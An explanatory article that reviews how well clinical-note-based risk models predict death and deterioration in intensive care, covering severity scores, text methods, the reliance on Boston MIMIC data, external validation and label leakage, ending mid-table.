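# How reliable are language-model risk predictions from clinical notes in intensive care?

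## What are text-based risk models in intensive care, and what makes one reliable?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients who need constant monitoring and often a machine to support their breathing or drugs to maintain their blood pressure. A text-based risk model is a computer program that uses clinical notes, alone or with structured data, to estimate the probability of an outcome, usually death in hospital but sometimes sepsis (organ failure caused by infection) or sudden deterioration. Clinical notes are free text, such as a doctor's account of why the patient came in, a nurse's report on the night shift or a radiologist's description of a chest X-ray. Structured data are numbers or codes, such as heart rate, laboratory results and diagnosis codes.

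An early risk estimate could support decisions about triage, how intensively to monitor a patient, and communication with families, according to *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026). Warning systems recalculate the risk every hour or so and alert a clinician when it crosses a threshold. Managers and researchers also use risk models to compare units, by checking the number of deaths in each unit against the number predicted.

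These uses require different kinds of accuracy. For triage, the model mostly has to rank patients correctly by risk. For comparisons between units, errors about single patients are acceptable if they cancel out over thousands. If a doctor tells a family that the chance of survival is one in three, about one in three similar patients should survive.

### What staff write in the first 48 hours

The first long document is usually the doctor's admission note. According to the systematic review *Sepsis prediction, early detection, and identification using clinical text for machine learning*, it can cover the current illness, the medical, social and family history, a physical examination, a probable diagnosis and a treatment plan. Progress notes then record the patient's condition and care. *Transfers from intensive care unit to hospital ward*, a study of 447 patient records from several hospitals,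 found that ICU teams wrote an average of 2.4 progress notes per patient per day. Most lines in these notes gave examination findings and test results, and fewer gave the plan. Clinicians in the study wrote 97 per cent of the notes by hand, so a model could have used them only after transcription.

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes the notes nurses write at the end of each shift as a mix of history, physical and psychological state, medication and test results, full of non-standard abbreviations and misspellings. After software removed the common words, one nursing note included "borderline hypotension md's aware gi maroon stool x1", which means that the patient's blood pressure was borderline low, the doctors knew, and there were signs of bleeding in the gut.

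Patients have few notes early in an intensive care stay. *Towards unstructured mortality prediction with free-text clinical notes* (Hashir and Sawhney, 2019) counted notes for adult patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston hospital. The average stay had 3.5 notes after 12 hours, 4.8 after 24 and 9.3 after 48. Many admissions also lack some types of note. In the same database, 83 per cent have a radiology report, but only 19 per cent have a note in the physician category (*FineEHR*, 2023). *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (2021) found a new note roughly every 12 hours in MIMIC-III, whereas nurses charted vital signs about once an hour. A model that issues hourly alerts will therefore use the same text many times.

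### Severity scores, the older alternative

Intensive care units used severity scores to estimate risk long before computers analysed clinical notes. These scores convert a fixed list of measurements and facts about the patient into points or a probability of death. The first for a general ICU population was APACHE (Acute Physiology, Age, and Chronic Health Evaluation). As Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues recount in *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (2016), a panel of experts used their judgement to assign its points, giving more for more abnormal physiology. APACHE II cut the list from 34 variables to 12. APACHE III derived its weights from data through logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Two other families of scores, the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) and the Mortality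 Prediction Model, changed in the same way.

The current version, APACHE IV, uses measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis from the first 24 hours. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes its main use as comparing hospitals. APACHE IV gives no prediction for some patients, including those with burns and those who stay less than four hours.

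Most scores of this kind also discard information by using only the single worst value of each measurement, so a brief rise in heart rate counts the same as a sustained one (Marafino, Park and colleagues, 2018, *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing*). A trained nurse needs about 30 minutes per patient to collect the APACHE variables by hand. According to Johnson and colleagues, none of these scores gave risk percentages accurate enough to guide decisions about individual patients.

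Severity scores are nonetheless a weak baseline for a new model. Ismukhamedova and colleagues predicted death within 30 days for 9,806 Boston patients held out of training, all from the hospital that supplied the training data. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SAPS-II reached 0.793, and SOFA, a score of organ failure, 0.731. A plain logistic regression on structured data from the first six hours reached 0.884 without any text. A text-based model may therefore beat SAPS-II only because it uses more data, so the fairer comparison is with a good model built on structured data.

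### Four ways to turn text into a risk

The simplest method counts words. Software pools a patient's notes and gives each word a weight that rises with its frequency in those notes and falls with the number of patients whose notes contain it. A common form of the calculation is:

weight = (1 + log of the word's count) × log(all patients ÷ patients whose notes contain the word)

Suppose that among 1,000 patients, "ECMO", a form of artificial heart and lung support, appears in the notes of 10 and "plan" in the notes of 950. With natural logarithms, a single mention of "ECMO" weighs about 4.6 and one of "plan" about 0.05. Taking the logarithm of the count limits the effect of copied and pasted text, because a word that appears eight times weighs only about three times as much as it would if it appeared once. The weights then go into a logistic regression, which learns from past patients how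 much each word should raise or lower the predicted risk.

Marafino and colleagues built such a model to predict death in hospital, using the first 24 hours of notes and structured data on 101,196 patients at two California hospitals and the Boston hospital. "Shock" and "pupils fixed" were associated with death, and "awake" and "extubated" with survival. When they pooled the three hospitals and tested on patients left out of training, the AUROC was 0.922. This type of model ignores word order, but including two-word phrases did not appear to improve their predictions.

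Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned patterns of word use from a large body of text. The network turns each piece of the note into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "fixed" gets different numbers after "pupils" than after "fracture". A small final layer converts those numbers into a probability. Training compares the predicted probability for each past patient with the actual outcome and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error.

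van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, fine-tuned models in this way to predict death in hospital, among other outcomes, and tested them on held-out patients from the same Boston hospital. They had few real admission notes, so they rebuilt 48,745 of them from discharge summaries, keeping only the sections a doctor would know on arrival. The writer of a discharge summary knows how the stay ended. The team had to filter out phrases such as "patient deceased", an obvious case of label leakage, meaning input that gives the outcome away.

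A language model can also prepare the text for a separate model. It can extract facts, for instance by answering "is this patient on a ventilator?" for every note, and record the answers as columns in a table. Or it can convert each note into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the note's content. This step involves no training on patient outcomes.

Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, used the embedding approach. ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on hospital notes, encoded the latest radiology report, and a second network combined this encoding with vital signs and laboratory values. The target was death, a first dose of blood-pressure drugs or the start of ventilation within 24 hours, again with training and test patients from the Boston hospital. The AUROC was 0.786 for the combination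 and 0.527, barely above guessing, for the text alone. A third of the stays had no radiology report, so the text-only result reflects limited input as much as the method.

Embeddings do not necessarily predict risk better than word counts. Mahbub, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Unstructured clinical notes within the 24 hours since admission*, used each in a logistic regression to predict death on the second day after admission, training and testing on MIMIC-III patients. Word counts reached an AUROC of 0.864, and embeddings from PubMedBERT, a model trained on medical articles, reached 0.837. The test set included only about 100 deaths, so the difference could easily be noise, but the embeddings showed no advantage.

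The simplest way to get a risk prediction is for a clinician or a program to give a general-purpose large language model the note and ask a question such as "what is the probability that this patient dies in hospital?" The model answers with a number. This stated probability is easy to obtain because it needs no local training data, but for the same reason, no step in the process adjusts the number to match how often such patients die.

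### Why long records get cut

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Models in the BERT family, including ClinicalBERT and PubMedBERT, accept at most 512 tokens, less than a page of notes. They compare every token with every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. Mahbub and colleagues found that covering most patients' notes from just the first day would require a limit of about 2,000 tokens. They split the text into blocks of 510 tokens, ran each block through the model and averaged the results, which can dilute the effect of one alarming sentence.

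Other teams drop text, and they drop different parts of it:

- Caicedo-Torres and Gutierrez (2020), in *ISeeU2*, pooled each patient's nursing notes from the first 48 hours and kept 500 words, cutting from the beginning.
- In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025), the researchers kept the longest notes from the first 24 hours, on the grounds that shorter notes often reappear inside longer ones.
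- In *Multimodal Prompt Learning with Irregular EHRs for Robust Monitoring* (2026), they kept the latest five notes from the first 48 hours, at up to 1,024 tokens each.

All three models predicted death in Boston patients, but a sentence written on the first night could be in one model's input and missing from another's. In the *ISeeU2* data, patients who died had an average of 1,431 words of nursing notes and survivors had 1,233, so truncation removes more text from the patients who matter most to the prediction. Current general-purpose models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for most whole stays, but researchers still have to choose which notes to include.

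### Why so much rests on one Boston hospital

MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) is a series of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the records of 38,597 adult patients from 2001 to 2012, including notes by nurses and doctors. In-hospital mortality was 11.5 per cent. Researchers anywhere can use the database after taking a course on research with human subjects and signing an agreement. Its successor, described in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023), covers 2008 to 2019. PhysioNet, the site that distributes it, lists 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports, but no nursing notes or doctors' progress notes. Ismukhamedova and colleagues, who limited themselves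 to the first six hours, found a usable radiology report for only 19.6 per cent of stays.

eICU covers 200,859 unit stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, but Pollard and colleagues removed its free-text notes to protect patients' privacy. Names and dates are harder to find and remove in a nurse's shorthand than in a table, which largely explains why research on these models depends on notes from Boston. Ismukhamedova and colleagues tested their models on eICU, Stanford patients and a Swiss database, but none of the three had notes, so they could test only the part of the models that uses structured data.

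ClinicalBERT was trained on MIMIC-III notes, so it may already have processed text about patients in a MIMIC-IV test set. Moving from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV does not solve this problem, because both datasets come from the same hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012. Mahbub and colleagues chose PubMedBERT partly to avoid it.

### How to count right and wrong flags

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. To act on a ranking, a hospital picks a threshold and flags everyone above it. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, a model with a sensitivity of 80 per cent (the share of deaths it flags) and a specificity of 85 per cent (the share of survivors it does not flag) will flag 80 patients who die and 135 who survive.

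| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 135 | 215 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 765 | 785 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who die, is 80 out of 215, or 37 per cent. Nearly two in three flags are wrong, even though sensitivity and specificity both look high, because survivors outnumber deaths nine to one. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients died, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 16 correct flags and 147 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to 10 per cent. The first case is close to that of a real model, *ISeeU2*, which had a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent on Boston patients of whom 9.8 per cent died. Its positive predictive value works out to just under a third.

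A lower threshold catches more deaths but raises more false alarms. AUROC summarises how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. These 1,000 patients form 90,000 pairs of one who died and one who survived, and an AUROC of 0.85 means that the patient who died has the higher score in 76,500 of them. AUROC does not depend directly on how common death is, so it can be high even when most flags are wrong. AUPRC shows this problem better because it summarises the positive predictive value across thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the outcome, which is 0.10 in the example. Sadanandan's combined model had an AUPRC of 0.19 where 2.8 per cent of hourly samples preceded a deterioration. That is almost seven times better than chance, but most alarms would still be false.

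Sensitivity and specificity are comparable across papers only if the papers treat the same outcome as positive. Mahbub and colleagues treated survival as the positive outcome, so their sensitivity is the share of survivors the model identified, and the share of deaths it missed is one minus their specificity.

### Three tests of reliability

A reliable model ranks patients correctly, so that those who go on to die or deteriorate mostly score higher than those who do not. It is also calibrated, meaning that of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, about 30 have the outcome. It keeps both properties when the hospital, the style of the notes or the mix of patients changes. Researchers check this directly through external validation, running the unchanged model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. *ISeeU2*, Sadanandan's model and the models of Mahbub and colleagues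 have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87, all from patients at the hospital that supplied the training data.

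## Do notes improve predictions, and does the improvement hold at another hospital?

Researchers measure what notes add by building two models on the same patients, one with structured data alone and one with the notes as well, and comparing their scores on patients held out of training. The comparison is fair only if nothing else differs between the models. To find out whether the improvement holds elsewhere, researchers also have to test both models at another hospital that can supply notes. Two large American studies did this, one in intensive care and one on general wards, and their results conflict.

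### Three hospitals and a thousand common words

Marafino and colleagues ran the intensive care study. Their 101,196 patients, 10.4 per cent of whom died in hospital, came from 20 ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and at Mills-Peninsula, a 403-bed community hospital south of San Francisco. They predicted death in hospital from the first 24 hours of data, and built up their logistic regression in steps:

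1. The baseline used only the highest and lowest value of each vital sign and laboratory test, 48 variables in all, as a stand-in for a severity score.
2. The next version added measures of spread and trend, such as whether a patient's consciousness score was rising or falling. That made 192 variables.
3. The full version added a weight for each of the 1,000 most common terms in the hospital's notes.

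When the team pooled the three hospitals, adding trends raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.899, and adding notes as well raised it to 0.922. In 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, adding notes ranked about 23 more pairs correctly. The AUPRC, where guessing would score 0.10, rose from 0.265 to 0.434 with trends and to 0.545 with notes added. Trends improved both scores more than notes did, and they required only fuller use of measurements the hospitals already stored.

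The team trained each version at one hospital and tested it at the other two. This shows how a model performs at a new hospital, which a pooled test cannot do because its training data include patients from every hospital. The table gives two AUROCs for each pair of hospitals, one for each choice of training hospital.

| Pair of hospitals | Highest and lowest values | With trends | With trends and notes |
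|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF and Boston | 0.838, 0.867 | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.897, 0.923 |
| UCSF and Mills-Peninsula | 0.604, 0.781 | 0.801, 0.823 | 0.878, 0.894 |
| Boston and Mills-Peninsula | 0.714, 0.729 | 0.803, 0.814 | 0.854, 0.857 |

The paper's main text reports 0.923 for a model trained at UCSF and tested in Boston, but a footnote to the table implies that the model was trained in Boston and tested at UCSF. It is therefore unclear whether models do better when moved from a teaching hospital to a community hospital or the other way round.

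Adding notes raised the AUROC in all six tests, by 0.021 to 0.077 over the version with trends. The gain was largest between UCSF and Mills-Peninsula and smallest between the two teaching hospitals, where the structured model already transferred well. This is good evidence that simple word weights can work at a hospital outside the training data, even though its staff may write differently.

The size of the gains is less certain. An AUROC of 0.604 is very low for a model built on extreme values, given that SAPS-II, which also uses them, reached 0.793 in Boston in the study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues. The hospitals may have differed in something other than their patients' condition, such as how often staff ordered a test, and notes could then look valuable partly because they made up for that difference. UCSF and Mills-Peninsula also used the same brand of record software, which may have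 made their notes more alike. The table doesn't include any model's score at the hospital where it was trained, so we can't tell how much accuracy each model lost at the other hospital.

Marafino and colleagues checked for an obvious form of label leakage. Of the patients who died, 14.7 per cent died within the first 24 hours, so their notes could have included "expired" or "CMO" (comfort measures only). No such terms were among the 1,000 terms at any hospital, and the gains were similar when the team repeated the analysis on patients still alive at 24 hours.

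The paper also reports a death rate of 92.3 per cent in the "top decile of predicted mortality". This more likely refers to patients whose predicted risk was above 90 per cent, a much smaller group, than to the riskiest tenth of patients. If it meant the riskiest tenth, about 9,340 of 10,120 people would have died, or 89 per cent of all deaths in the study. The AUPRC would then be at least about 0.70, even if the model had ranked every survivor in that group above everyone in it who died, but the reported value is 0.545.

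### Medical terms from ward notes in Chicago and Wisconsin

The ward study, *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2025), used more patients and found almost no benefit from notes. The researchers trained their models on 284,302 patients at the University of Chicago and tested them on 248,055 at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The models predicted death or direct transfer to intensive care within the next 24 hours. About 5 per cent of patients deteriorated in this way during their stay, so these patients were less sick than the ICU patients in the three-hospital study.

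A program searched the notes for medical terms and replaced each one with a code from a standard vocabulary, so that "headache" became C0018681. For each prediction, the models received up to 360 of the most recent distinct codes instead of the text, along with 55 structured variables. Using codes could help a model work at another hospital, because two doctors who use different words for the same condition should get the same code.

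The structured data alone gave an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPRC of 0.199 in Wisconsin. The researchers then tried five ways of adding the codes:

- Grouping them into 1,077 clusters of similar meaning gave the same two scores, to three decimal places.
- Converting each code's name into an embedding gave the best AUPRC, 0.208, but lowered the AUROC to 0.859.
- Marking which of 1,232 diagnosis groups appeared in the notes gave 0.866 and 0.194.
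- The other two methods let the network learn its own numbers for each code or diagnosis group. They cut the AUPRC to 0.158 and 0.166, well below the model without notes.

A team that had tried only one of these methods could have reported a small gain, no effect or a clear loss. The differences also shrink at a practical threshold, where each model flags the riskiest 5 per cent of observations. The clustered model then caught 52 per cent of deteriorations, and 12.5 per cent of its flags were correct, compared with averages of 51 and 12.3 per cent across all the models.

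The researchers suggest that the codes may repeat what the structured data already contain, or add more noise than information. Their main results all come from Wisconsin, so they do not show whether the codes helped in Chicago but not in Wisconsin, or helped in neither place. They also caution that testing extracted terms cannot show how useful the full text would be.

### Neural models and the missing external test

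Most newer models for intensive care replace word counts with a neural language model. Adding notes improves their predictions slightly, and nearly all of these improvements were found in patients at the hospital where the model was trained.

In *Towards Accurate and Reliable ICU Outcome Prediction* (2025), Ruan, Tan and colleagues predicted death in hospital for 38,469 Boston patients in MIMIC-III, using 37 structured variables and the notes from the first 24 hours, cut to 512 tokens. Their method allows for one source being uninformative. The structured data and the notes each produce three numbers that add up to 1: support for death, support for survival, and a remainder for "don't know". A formula from belief function theory, which is used to combine uncertain evidence, multiplies the two sets together, discards the products that pair support for death with support for survival, and rescales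 the rest.

Suppose the structured data give 0.6 for death, 0.1 for survival and 0.3 for "don't know", and the notes give 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The contradictory products are 0.6 × 0.2 and 0.1 × 0.2, which add up to 0.14 and leave 0.86. The combined numbers are then:

death = (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) ÷ 0.86 = 0.63

don't know = (0.3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.86 = 0.21

The method splits "don't know" evenly between the two outcomes, so the final risk is about 73 per cent, compared with 75 per cent from the structured data alone. Vague notes change the prediction much less than confident notes would.

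The best model without notes had an AUROC of 0.844 and an AUPRC of 0.460. With notes, the belief method reached 0.852 and 0.482. When Ruan and colleagues used the ordinary method of feeding the notes and the other data into one network, the AUROC was between 0.840 and 0.846, depending on the language model. That is about the same as without notes, so the gain depended as much on how they combined the sources as on the notes themselves.

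They also used a second dataset, from ICU patients with infections at a hospital in Zigong, China, where the only notes were nursing notes. They trained a new model on some of these patients and tested it on others, so this was not an external validation of the Boston model. The AUROC of 0.703 measures how well the method performs when a hospital trains a model from scratch on its own data.

*Development and external validation of a multimodal artificial intelligence mortality prediction model* (Mamandipoor, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) is easy to misread in a similar way. They trained models on Boston patients, using structured data, notes and chest X-rays from the first 24 hours to predict later death in hospital. They also tested models at other hospitals, including eight in the eICU database, where the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. But neither eICU nor the Swiss database they used has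 notes or X-rays, so every result from another hospital is for a model using only structured data.

Only the Boston tests used notes, and they don't isolate the notes' effect. On MIMIC-III patients who had notes, the AUROC was 0.905 with the changing structured data, such as vital signs and drugs. It rose to 0.913 when both the notes and fixed facts, such as age and chronic illnesses, were added. In a separate test without notes, on a slightly larger group of patients, adding only the fixed facts raised the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.916. The pattern was the same on MIMIC-IV, where the AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.913 with notes and fixed facts together, and from 0.912 to 0.921 with fixed facts alone. The notes may have added nothing, but the groups of patients differ, so this is not proof.

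Liu, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE-ICU*, come closest to the missing test of whether notes still improve predictions at another hospital. They predicted death in hospital for older ICU patients at a large American teaching hospital. They fine-tuned a language model on notes written before the patient reached intensive care, then combined its output with ten structured variables in a logistic regression. They ran internal, temporal and external validations, but in the abstract they claim that the model beat structured-only models, text-only models and the usual severity scores only in the internal and temporal ones. Citing the paper as evidence that the benefit of notes carries over to another hospital would therefore be a mistake.

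*Prognostic models of in-hospital mortality of intensive care patients* (2023), a systematic review of neural models that use text, found problems with methods, reporting or applicability in most studies and already recommended external and prospective validation. Of the five neural ICU models covered so far, by Sadanandan, Ismukhamedova, Ruan, Mamandipoor, Liu and their colleagues, only GRACE-ICU has been externally validated with notes included. The best evidence that notes help at an ICU where the model was not trained still comes from a 2018 regression model that used word counts.

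### Why the gains differ

| Study | Patients tested | Text used | Outcome | AUROC without notes | AUROC with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marafino and colleagues | ICU, different hospital from training | Common words, first 24 hours | Death in hospital | 0.801–0.888 | 0.854–0.923 |
| *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* | Wards, different hospital | Codes for medical terms | Death or ICU transfer within 24 hours | 0.870 | 0.859–0.870 |
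| Ruan and colleagues | ICU, Boston, same hospital | Notes from first 24 hours, cut to 512 tokens | Death in hospital | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Mamandipoor and colleagues | ICU, Boston (MIMIC-III), same hospital | Notes from first 24 hours | Death in hospital after 24 hours | 0.905 | 0.913, with fixed facts also added |
| Ismukhamedova and colleagues | ICU, Boston, same hospital | Radiology reports from first 6 hours | Death within 30 days | 0.897 | No reliable change |
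| Sadanandan | ICU, Boston, same hospital | Latest radiology report | Death, blood-pressure drugs or ventilation within 24 hours | 0.760 | 0.786 |

**The strength of the structured model** explains part of the pattern. Sadanandan added radiology reports to a model with a few vital signs and 16 laboratory values, and gained 0.025. Ismukhamedova and colleagues added them to a model with 1,587 structured variables and found no reliable gain. They kept the network design fixed and trained each version five times to measure how much scores varied by chance. The largest gain in AUPRC compatible with their data was 0.0068, about the same as the variation between training runs.

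How much notes improve predictions depends less on the structured model's score than on the data it includes. The three-hospital model with trends had an AUROC of 0.899 in the pooled data, and notes still helped. But its structured data covered only vital signs and laboratory tests, while some of its most influential words were "ECMO", "intubated", "extubated" and "meropenem", an antibiotic. These words describe treatments, which many hospitals also record as orders or ventilator settings. Mamandipoor and colleagues included drugs, ventilator settings and procedures in their structured data, and the notes added little. A study could test this by giving a structured model the treatments first and then adding the words. Until someone does this across several hospitals, it is hard to know how much of the 2018 gain required text.

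Full text and extracted terms carry different information. A code for "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) does not show whether the radiologist found one or ruled it out, unless the software also records that. Ruan and colleagues found that phrases such as "no pneumothorax" lowered their model's predicted risk. Word order cannot fully explain why notes help, though, because the three-hospital model ignored it and still predicted better with notes.

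Using more of the text also adds little to the combined model. With notes alone, Ruan and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.727 on MIMIC-III, using the first 512 tokens and a language model they did not retrain. Mamandipoor and colleagues split long notes into pieces, retrained the language model and reached 0.859 on the same database, though they left out stays shorter than 24 hours. Yet the combined model improved by no more than 0.008, most likely because much of what makes a note alarming also appears in the vital signs, laboratory results and drug orders.

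The hour of prediction determines which notes are available. At six hours, the only usable text in MIMIC-IV is the radiology report. At 24 hours, MIMIC-III also has notes by nurses and doctors. How far ahead the model predicts may matter too. In MIMIC-IV, the structured model of Mamandipoor and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.96 for deaths on the day after the first 24 hours, 0.91 for deaths later in the first week and 0.88 for deaths after that. Vital signs are most informative about imminent death, so notes have more room to improve predictions of later deaths, for which a history of cancer or frailty may matter more. Ismukhamedova and colleagues found no benefit from notes even at 30 days, but they had only early radiology reports.

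A later cut-off can also make notes look more useful than they are. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* tested the value of notes using discharge notes, with no early time window. Any gain from those notes does not apply to predictions made on the first day, before the discharge note is written.

Missing notes reduce the average benefit of adding notes to a model. In the six-hour study, only about a fifth of patients had a radiology report in time, so the reports could not have improved predictions for the rest. Other teams leave out patients without notes, which changes who is in the test. When Mamandipoor and colleagues kept only MIMIC-IV patients with both notes and X-rays, the group shrank from 60,087 to 9,881. Its death rate was 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the full group, and the AUROC of the model that used only structured data that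 change over time fell from 0.912 to 0.874. A hospital has to predict risk for every patient, including those without notes yet, so the gain it can expect is the one measured on all patients.

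## Is the model reading the illness or the clinicians' decisions?

The note "pupils fixed" records a sign of severe brain damage that would be there whether or not anyone wrote it down. "Looks worse, very worried" records a judgement, which may rest on things that appear nowhere else in the record. "Comfort measures only" records a decision by the team and the family to stop treating the illness and relieve symptoms instead, and the patient will probably die soon. "Family meeting" falls between judgement and decision. Staff may hold one just to update relatives, but in intensive care they often hold one because they doubt that the patient will recover.

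A model can use any of these phrases to rank patients correctly, which raises its AUROC. Some are less useful at the bedside. For example, a team that has written "comfort measures only" does not need a warning about that patient.

The same word can also appear in notes about recovering and dying patients. Staff usually remove a breathing tube because the patient can breathe alone, and in the word-count model of Marafino and colleagues "extubated" lowers the predicted risk, with a weight of −7.64, compared with 7.78 for "pupils fixed". But *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data* (Husmann, Yèche and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a Boston nursing note in which the family chose comfort measures and staff then removed the tube from a dying man. A model that only counts words gives "extubated" the same weight in both situations, so any correction has to come from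 the weights of other words in the notes.

### How the outcome gets into the input

Label leakage can enter a text-based risk model in at least six ways. The most obvious is through the discharge summary, which describes the death if the patient died.

Diagnosis codes show how large the effect can be, because coders assign them after discharge, using the signed notes from the whole stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from these codes alone. They used the records of 180,640 intensive care and emergency patients in MIMIC-IV and tested on later admissions to the same Boston hospital. The AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than that of published models with far more data. The most influential codes included "do not resuscitate" status, palliative care and brain death. The documentation of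 both MIMIC databases warns against using codes this way, yet 37 of the 92 frequently cited MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome of the same stay did so. Models that use discharge summaries have the same problem, since coders get much of their information from those summaries.

Entries about limiting treatment are harder to deal with because they can be in the record well before the patient dies. Under a "do not resuscitate" (DNR) order, staff do not try to restart the patient's heart if it stops. Some patients with a DNR order recover and go home, so the order only partly reveals the outcome, while withdrawal of life support reveals nearly all of it. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a guide to building hospital prediction models, gives the example of a model that predicts death as staff disconnect the ventilator at the family's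 decision, when the staff already expect that outcome.

Leakage from time stamps is easier to miss. Suppose a doctor opens a progress note at 8 a.m. and signs it at 3 p.m., after adding what the family decided at lunchtime. If the database stores the final text with the opening time, a model meant to predict at noon is given text written that afternoon. Ramadan and colleagues warn that many time stamps in hospital records don't reliably show when information became available, and they recommend using the time the record system stored the entry. Some documents in MIMIC-III, including discharge summaries and heart ultrasound reports, have a date but no time. Husmann and colleagues made the cautious choice to treat these as if staff had written them at the end of the day.

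Leakage also occurs when researchers count the input window back from the outcome, for example by taking the last 24 hours before death for patients who died and before discharge for survivors. Clinicians can't select notes this way, because they don't yet know whether a patient will die or be discharged. The survivors' notes will be full of ward transfers and normal diets. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common variant, in which the data run from admission to the event for patients who have it, and from admission to discharge for everyone else. Events that happen shortly before discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then reveal which patients did not have the event.

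Counting forward from each note's time stamp avoids this problem. In *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)*, Goodwin and Demner-Fushman (2022) built a public set of test tasks from MIMIC-III notes. They labelled each note by whether the patient died within 24, 48 or 72 hours of its time stamp, or within various longer periods. But their records can combine all the notes from one calendar day, so the text for a patient's last day could still include a note written after the death.

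The same patient can also appear in both the training and the test data, since MIMIC-III has 58,976 admissions but only 46,520 patients. This overlap distorts test results most when researchers split the data by note or by hour, because Monday's note can go into training and Tuesday's nearly identical note, with the same outcome, into the test. If they split by admission, the effect on predictions of death in hospital is less clear. A patient can die only once, so a fatal stay in the training data may raise the predicted risk for an earlier stay that the same patient survived. Readmission can happen to the same person many times, so there the overlap is more likely to inflate the model's measured performance.

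Pretraining can create an overlap between training and test data even when researchers split the patients properly. For example, ClinicalBERT's pretraining notes can describe how some MIMIC test patients died. The pretraining used no outcome labels, so the advantage is probably smaller than with the other routes, but Husmann and colleagues, who used such a network on MIMIC-III patients, did not measure it. Researchers could measure it by pretraining the network twice, with and without the test patients' notes, and comparing the results. An easier solution is to use a network pretrained on other text, such as PubMedBERT. Pretraining on a hospital's older notes is not a problem if they don't include the test patients.

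### A network that gave weight to "dnr"

Husmann and colleagues examined which notes mattered to their model's predictions. Every hour, the model used structured data and notes from Boston intensive care patients to predict whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours. The test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. For each prediction, the model gave every earlier note an attention weight, which set how much that note contributed.

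For one patient, the predictions made with and without notes diverged at hour 45, when the seventh note arrived. The network gave this note a high weight and began to predict imminent death. When the researchers traced the weights back to single words, "dnr" (do not resuscitate) stood out. After they split the note into shorter pieces, the piece with the highest weight included the words "please allow natural death". For a second patient, the predictions diverged at hour 63, at a note that described him as "waiting till morning to most likely be made dnr". The highlighted words also included "unresponsive", which describes his condition, and "tylenol", which is hard to explain.

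The second patient's last note described his death, and at that point the model predicted death with more than 90 per cent certainty. The researchers had intended to hide every patient's last note from the model to prevent this, and the paper does not explain why the model still gave weight to this one. Even if they had hidden it, "dnr" would have remained in the earlier notes.

These two patients were chosen as illustrations, and attention weights show how heavily the network weighted each word, not what it would have predicted without the word. The results for the whole test set are more informative. Adding all notes raised the AUPRC from 0.317 to 0.397, where guessing would score about 0.02. Adding only nursing notes raised it to 0.392. Adding physicians' notes made no difference. Husmann and colleagues suggest that doctors mostly summarise what the structured data already contain, while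 nurses add context about the patient's state.

Decisions to limit treatment may also explain some of the gain. The nursing notes included descriptions such as "periods of deep obtundation" (very reduced consciousness), but also the family's discussions about resuscitation. In a separate task, the model made a single prediction of death after 48 hours, and the notes raised the AUPRC by much less, from 0.498 to 0.527. This smaller gain is consistent with some of the benefit in the hourly task coming from entries near the end of life, but it could have other causes. The researchers did not repeat the analysis without the text about treatment limits, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the nurses' observations.

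Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, give an idea of how much the end of a stay can inflate a score. Their model had no text. Its input was a sequence of coded events, such as laboratory results and drugs, and the outcome was death in hospital. The researchers trained the network on patients from Boston and from an outpatient dataset, then applied it to Boston patients in MIMIC-IV and to patients from the many American hospitals in eICU. For eICU they left the network unchanged but trained the final prediction step on local patients, so this was only partly an external validation. They describe windows of 24 hours, 48 hours and the full stay, but report results only for the last two:

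| Patients | Method | AUROC, first 48 hours | AUROC, full stay |
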